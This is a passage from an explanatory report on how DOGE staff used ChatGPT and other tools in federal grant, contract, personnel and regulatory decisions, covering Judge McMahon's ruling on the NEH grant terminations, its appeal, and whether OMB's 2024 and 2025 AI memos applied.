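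The judge did not rule that the scholars had a right to notice and a hearing. Her ruling is easy to misread on this point because the Fifth Amendment guarantees both due process and equal protection against the federal government. ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief of the American Council of Learned Societies and two other associations, argued the same three grounds. A due process claim would first have had to show that the Constitution protects an interest in a grant already awarded, which is debatable.

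McMahon also left the administrative-law claim undecided. The scholars had originally argued that the mass termination was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, partly because nobody had considered the grants individually. But two emergency orders of the Supreme Court in 2025 cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about canceled grants, which may belong instead in the Court of Federal Claims, the court for money claims against the government. McMahon didn't resolve the question because the scholars had already won on other grounds and would gain nothing more.

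There is therefore no ruling that choosing grants by asking ChatGPT a one-line question is unlawfully arbitrary. McMahon harshly criticized the process, but she did so in support of the constitutional grounds for her decision. *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, misses this when it describes the decision as treating the AI process as evidence of "arbitrary agency action".

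### What would have been unlawful without AI

All three violations would have remained without ChatGPT. Fox would have had no authority to end the grants even if he had read every application himself. The staff ratings and his keyword searches targeted the same disfavored subjects as the ChatGPT prompt. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether DOGE's classifications were coherent, because the fault lay in singling out grants for their ideas.

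The history of the case supports this. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations because the scholars were likely to win on free speech grounds. She had no detailed information about the use of ChatGPT then, and she was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without authority. Later evidence of who controlled the lists persuaded her, and it would have done so even if Fox had not used ChatGPT.

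ChatGPT let two people with no background in the humanities produce reasons for over a thousand grants in a few weeks. It also made the plaintiffs' case easier to prove. Fox's spreadsheet preserved the question and the answers, so the plaintiffs could quote his criterion word for word. They would have had less evidence if he had skimmed the descriptions and decided privately.

The ruling does not forbid all use of the same technology. For example, the NEH's chair could lawfully ask a model to find grantees with overdue financial reports, have staff check each one, and then decide.

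### The appeal

The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal is pending as of December 2026. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the legal advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, describes the court as still considering the equal protection question. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal, from August 2025, over claims that McMahon dismissed.

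McMahon's order requires the government to rescind the terminations and bars it from giving the money to anyone else. In August she had 2.5 percent of the payments set aside for possible lawyers' fees.

The government's best argument is probably that the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. If it wins with that argument, the ruling about ChatGPT would lose its force even though no higher court had disagreed with it.

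### Federal employees

There is much less evidence about the use of AI in personnel decisions. On February 22, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, emailed federal employees asking them to list about five things they had done in the past week. Musk wrote on X that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. Two days later, NBC News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the replies would be fed into a language model to determine whether each person's work was essential.

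The emails are documented, but the use of a model to assess the replies remains unconfirmed. Musk described the exercise as a check that employees had a pulse and could answer an email, and the personnel office told agencies that replying was voluntary. No public evidence shows that anyone lost a job because of a model's assessment of a reply. Such an assessment would have been a poor test anyway, because five lines about a job show little except how well the employee writes.

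AutoRIF (short for "automated reduction in force") often comes up in the same discussions. Wired reported in February 2025 that DOGE engineers were editing the program, which the Defense Department had developed decades earlier to help with layoffs. Federal layoff rules rank employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. Ordinary software can do that ranking, and Wired did not establish that AutoRIF used AI. Unless better evidence emerges, AutoRIF belongs with criticism of DOGE's layoffs rather than of its use of AI.

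In April 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. That denial doesn't cover the alleged monitoring, so the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

An October 2026 court ruling on access to federal personnel data is relevant to privacy, but it doesn't settle whether an agency may use a language model to assess its staff.

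Employees have clearer procedural rights than grantees. Before firing most career employees who have finished probation, an agency must by law give them 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, at least seven days to answer, and a written decision. They can appeal that decision to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. In *Stone v. FDIC* (1999), a federal appeals court held that an agency violates due process if the official deciding on a dismissal receives new and important information that the employee never saw. A secret rating by a language model could well count as such information.

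Layoffs normally require 60 days' notice but no finding that the employee did anything wrong. Probationary employees, whom the administration dismissed by the thousands in February 2025, have much weaker rights and can usually appeal only on narrow grounds. If an agency used a model to pick people to fire, probationary employees would be the least likely to find out.

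## What the White House budget office's 2025 AI rules required

OMB, the White House budget office, writes rules for AI use across the executive branch. The rules require much of what critics found missing at the VA and the NEH, including testing before use, a written assessment and a way to appeal.

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memos that replaced two from 2024. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers the use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying it. The older memo on use, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was therefore still in force in March 2025, when DOGE staff wrote the VA's contract tool and sent grant descriptions to ChatGPT.

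Trump had already revoked the Biden executive order behind the 2024 memo. But the revocation did not address what agencies had done under that order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Congress had also passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring OMB to write such guidance, as Friedler and Selbst explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025).

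### Which AI counts as high-impact

Most of the duties apply only to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as "AI with an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions". The effect of the decision must be "legal, material, binding, or significant", and it must fall on at least one of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
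- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

OMB doesn't define "a principal basis", though the word "a" suggests that a decision can have several. OMB does say that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The VA's reply that its staff reviewed every contract is therefore a defense only if the reviewers decided mainly on grounds other than the AI's output. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a use can fall in a sensitive category and still not be high-impact if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

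A footnote in the buying memo has "the primary basis" instead, which would cover much less. The difference is probably a drafting error, because the same footnote refers back to the definition in M-25-21.

### What agencies had to do

For high-impact AI, the 2025 memo on use sets seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before use.** An agency that can't inspect a company's model can send it questions and check the answers.
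2. **An impact assessment.** It covers the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
3. **Monitoring** for errors and harm after the AI is in use.
4. **Training** for the people who act on its output.
5. **Human oversight** suited to the stakes, with someone accountable.
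6. **Human review and a chance to appeal** for people whom the decision harms, "when appropriate".
7. **Feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. They must stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet them.

An agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint, can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilot programs are also exempt from the practices if the officer certifies them.

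Nearly every agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

### What changed from 2024

In a White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI and said the new policies would increase public trust. The earlier safeguards largely survived. Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change because OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, the inventories, the minimum practices and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that doesn't comply. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working in the Biden White House, so she has some interest in finding that it lasted, but a comparison of the two texts supports their finding.

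The 2025 minimum practices omit two duties from OMB's 2024 memo that would have mattered greatly to people affected by DOGE's decisions. Agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, let them opt out in favor of a human decision. The right to appeal remains, but people who don't know that AI was involved are unlikely to appeal against its mistakes.

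OMB also dropped the requirement to test whether a system works worse for some demographic groups. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objected to the loss of civil rights requirements. The title slightly overstates the change, since the 2025 impact assessment must still cover civil rights and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

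### Which rules applied to DOGE's tools

| Use | When | Memo in force | Minimum practices due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' replies about their work (reported) | From February 2025 | 2024 | Since December 1, 2024 |
| VA contract tool | From March 2025 | 2024, then 2025 from April 3 | Since December 1, 2024, then by April 3, 2026 |
| NEH grant review | March 2025, with letters on April 1 to 3 | 2024 | Since December 1, 2024 |
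| SweetREX | Slides dated July 1, 2025 | 2025 | By April 3, 2026 |

The earlier uses fell under the stricter memo and took place after its deadline. Agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but only before October 15, 2024. These tools didn't exist then, so a waiver was the only remaining option.

The new memo gave agencies another year to meet requirements that had been due since December. Trump had started the review of the old memos in January, so the timing, though convenient for DOGE, isn't evidence of a favor.

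The grants are the strongest case for a breach. The 2024 memo called the relevant category "rights-impacting" AI and expressly included freedom of speech and protection from discrimination in its definition. Judge McMahon found that the government had violated both. ChatGPT's output probably wasn't a principal basis for decisions on grants that NEH staff had already rated as related to DEI. But for grants that staff had rated not applicable, ChatGPT's answer supplied the reason on DOGE's list, and it's hard to identify a more important documented reason.

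If the definition applied, the agency had to test and assess the tool and tell affected people about it. The letters did not mention ChatGPT. The NEH's acting chairman didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, so his agency very probably had not tested it first. The agency could easily have run a basic test by giving ChatGPT fifty descriptions that a humanities specialist had already sorted and counting the disagreements.

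The case that the rules covered the contract tool is weaker, even though the tool's errors are well documented. A company that loses a contract loses money, but neither memo lists government contracts among the interests it protects. The better argument is about safety. The 2024 memo also covered AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with the potential to significantly affect human life or well-being. Decisions about maintaining ceiling lifts for patients fit that description, while decisions about office internet service mostly don't.

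The 2024 memo required agencies to review every current or planned use of AI to see whether it fell into a protected category. Lavingia had a working version of the tool on his second day, which left very little time for that review. The VA could argue that the tool's flags can't have decided much, since most of the flagged contracts survived, but nobody outside the department knows how much the flags counted for the contracts that ended.

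HUD staff had to treat SweetREX's proposed deletions from regulations as the default, so its output came close to being a principal basis for what they proposed. Repealing a rule about heating in apartments would affect health and safety. The 2025 definition is broader here because OMB removed a limit. In 2024, the rights category covered only decisions about "a specific individual or entity", which excluded general rules.

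But it would be hard to prove that HUD broke the rules, because it had until April 2026 to document the practices and no repeal is known to have relied on the tool. HUD could perhaps also have called its work a pilot.

**Personnel.** Under both memos, AI that agencies use for performance management or termination is presumed to be covered. Under the 2024 memo, the AI only had to "significantly influence" the outcome. That memo also listed workplace surveillance, which would have covered the alleged monitoring of messages at the Environmental Protection Agency. The 2025 list omits it, although the general definition still protects privacy and civil liberties. If the reports are true, these personnel uses were the most clearly covered, but they also have the least evidence.

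### Two possible gaps

It is unclear whether the memos bind the US DOGE Service, which is part of the White House. They apply to agencies as defined in a federal records law, 44 U.S.C. § 3502(1), which expressly includes the Executive Office of the President, so on a plain reading they cover the Service. The administration could argue that a body that only advises the president isn't an agency. Courts have accepted that argument for some White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which has a similar definition.

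But the answer matters less for the four uses, because the memos cover AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, and the VA, the NEH and HUD are all agencies. A DOGE employee who sorts the NEH's grants with ChatGPT is using it on the NEH's behalf, regardless of who employs him.

OMB's buying memo has useful protections, but it does leave a gap. Agencies must test products before they choose one, and contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. These rules apply only to contracts that agencies put out for bids from September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older ones. They wouldn't cover an employee who opens ChatGPT in a browser, or someone who, like Lavingia, uses a model the agency has already bought. In such cases, only the memo on use applies, along with the generative AI policy that OMB said each agency should write by the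 end of December 2025.

### Claims that DOGE broke the rules

On April 16, 2025, more than 40 House Democrats wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. Their letter, *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI* (Beyer, Levin, Stansbury and colleagues, 2025), said it was "clear" that DOGE had not met the standards of the 2024 memos. Most of its examples concern data security and Musk's conflicts of interest, which are serious but fall mainly under other laws, such as the Privacy Act. The letter's questions are better than its examples. The members asked whether DOGE had used AI to recommend decisions about employees, contracts or funding, how each use complied with the law, and what "search query and rationale" lay behind each funding decision. A full answer would have revealed the NEH prompt months before the scholars' lawyers got it.

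Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, worried more about public trust. In *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (2025), he argued that DOGE's "reckless, opaque" use of AI clashed with OMB's own aims and could turn people against good uses of AI in government. His main example, the monitoring of staff messages, remains unconfirmed. He argued more convincingly that the safeguards are worth little if Chief AI Officers grant waivers freely.

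Writing for the research institute Data & Society, Marwick and Chen (2025) told a House committee in *Statement for the Record* that the 2025 guidance was "well-aligned" with what responsible buying requires, and urged Congress to make agencies follow it. They also argued that a poor AI system can still be useful to officials as a "technocratic smokescreen" for cuts they already want. That argument fits the NEH case quite well. It also suggests a limit to the minimum practices, because officials who want a pretext have no reason to test whether the model is right.

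Democracy Forward sued four agencies in October 2025 for documents on whether and how they had used AI to carry out Trump's policies, according to Government Executive's *Nonprofit sues 4 agencies for details on AI use* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union has requested records too.

People who lost grants or jobs can't easily enforce the rules. OMB wrote that its 2024 memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A scholar could cite the missing test as evidence of carelessness, but would have to sue under another law to win. The agencies and OMB do most of the enforcing, and OMB answers to the same president as DOGE did.

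### Compliance since the deadline

The inventories have been little help in tracing DOGE's tools. HUD's inventory doesn't list SweetREX. Because the inventories list only current and planned uses, once a year, they can also miss a script that someone writes in two days and runs for a few weeks.

Compliance is patchy for the AI that agencies do list. FedScoop reported in 2026 that some high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, published its inventory late and didn't sort its uses by risk. The agency said it had not had to end any use for breaking the rules, but this isn't very reassuring because its inventory doesn't show which uses the strictest rules cover.

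GAO found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address the main privacy risks, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. The report came out on March 26, 2026, eight days before the deadline, so it offers little evidence of whether agencies complied. In April, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil-liberties group, reviewed the memo's first year and found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure.
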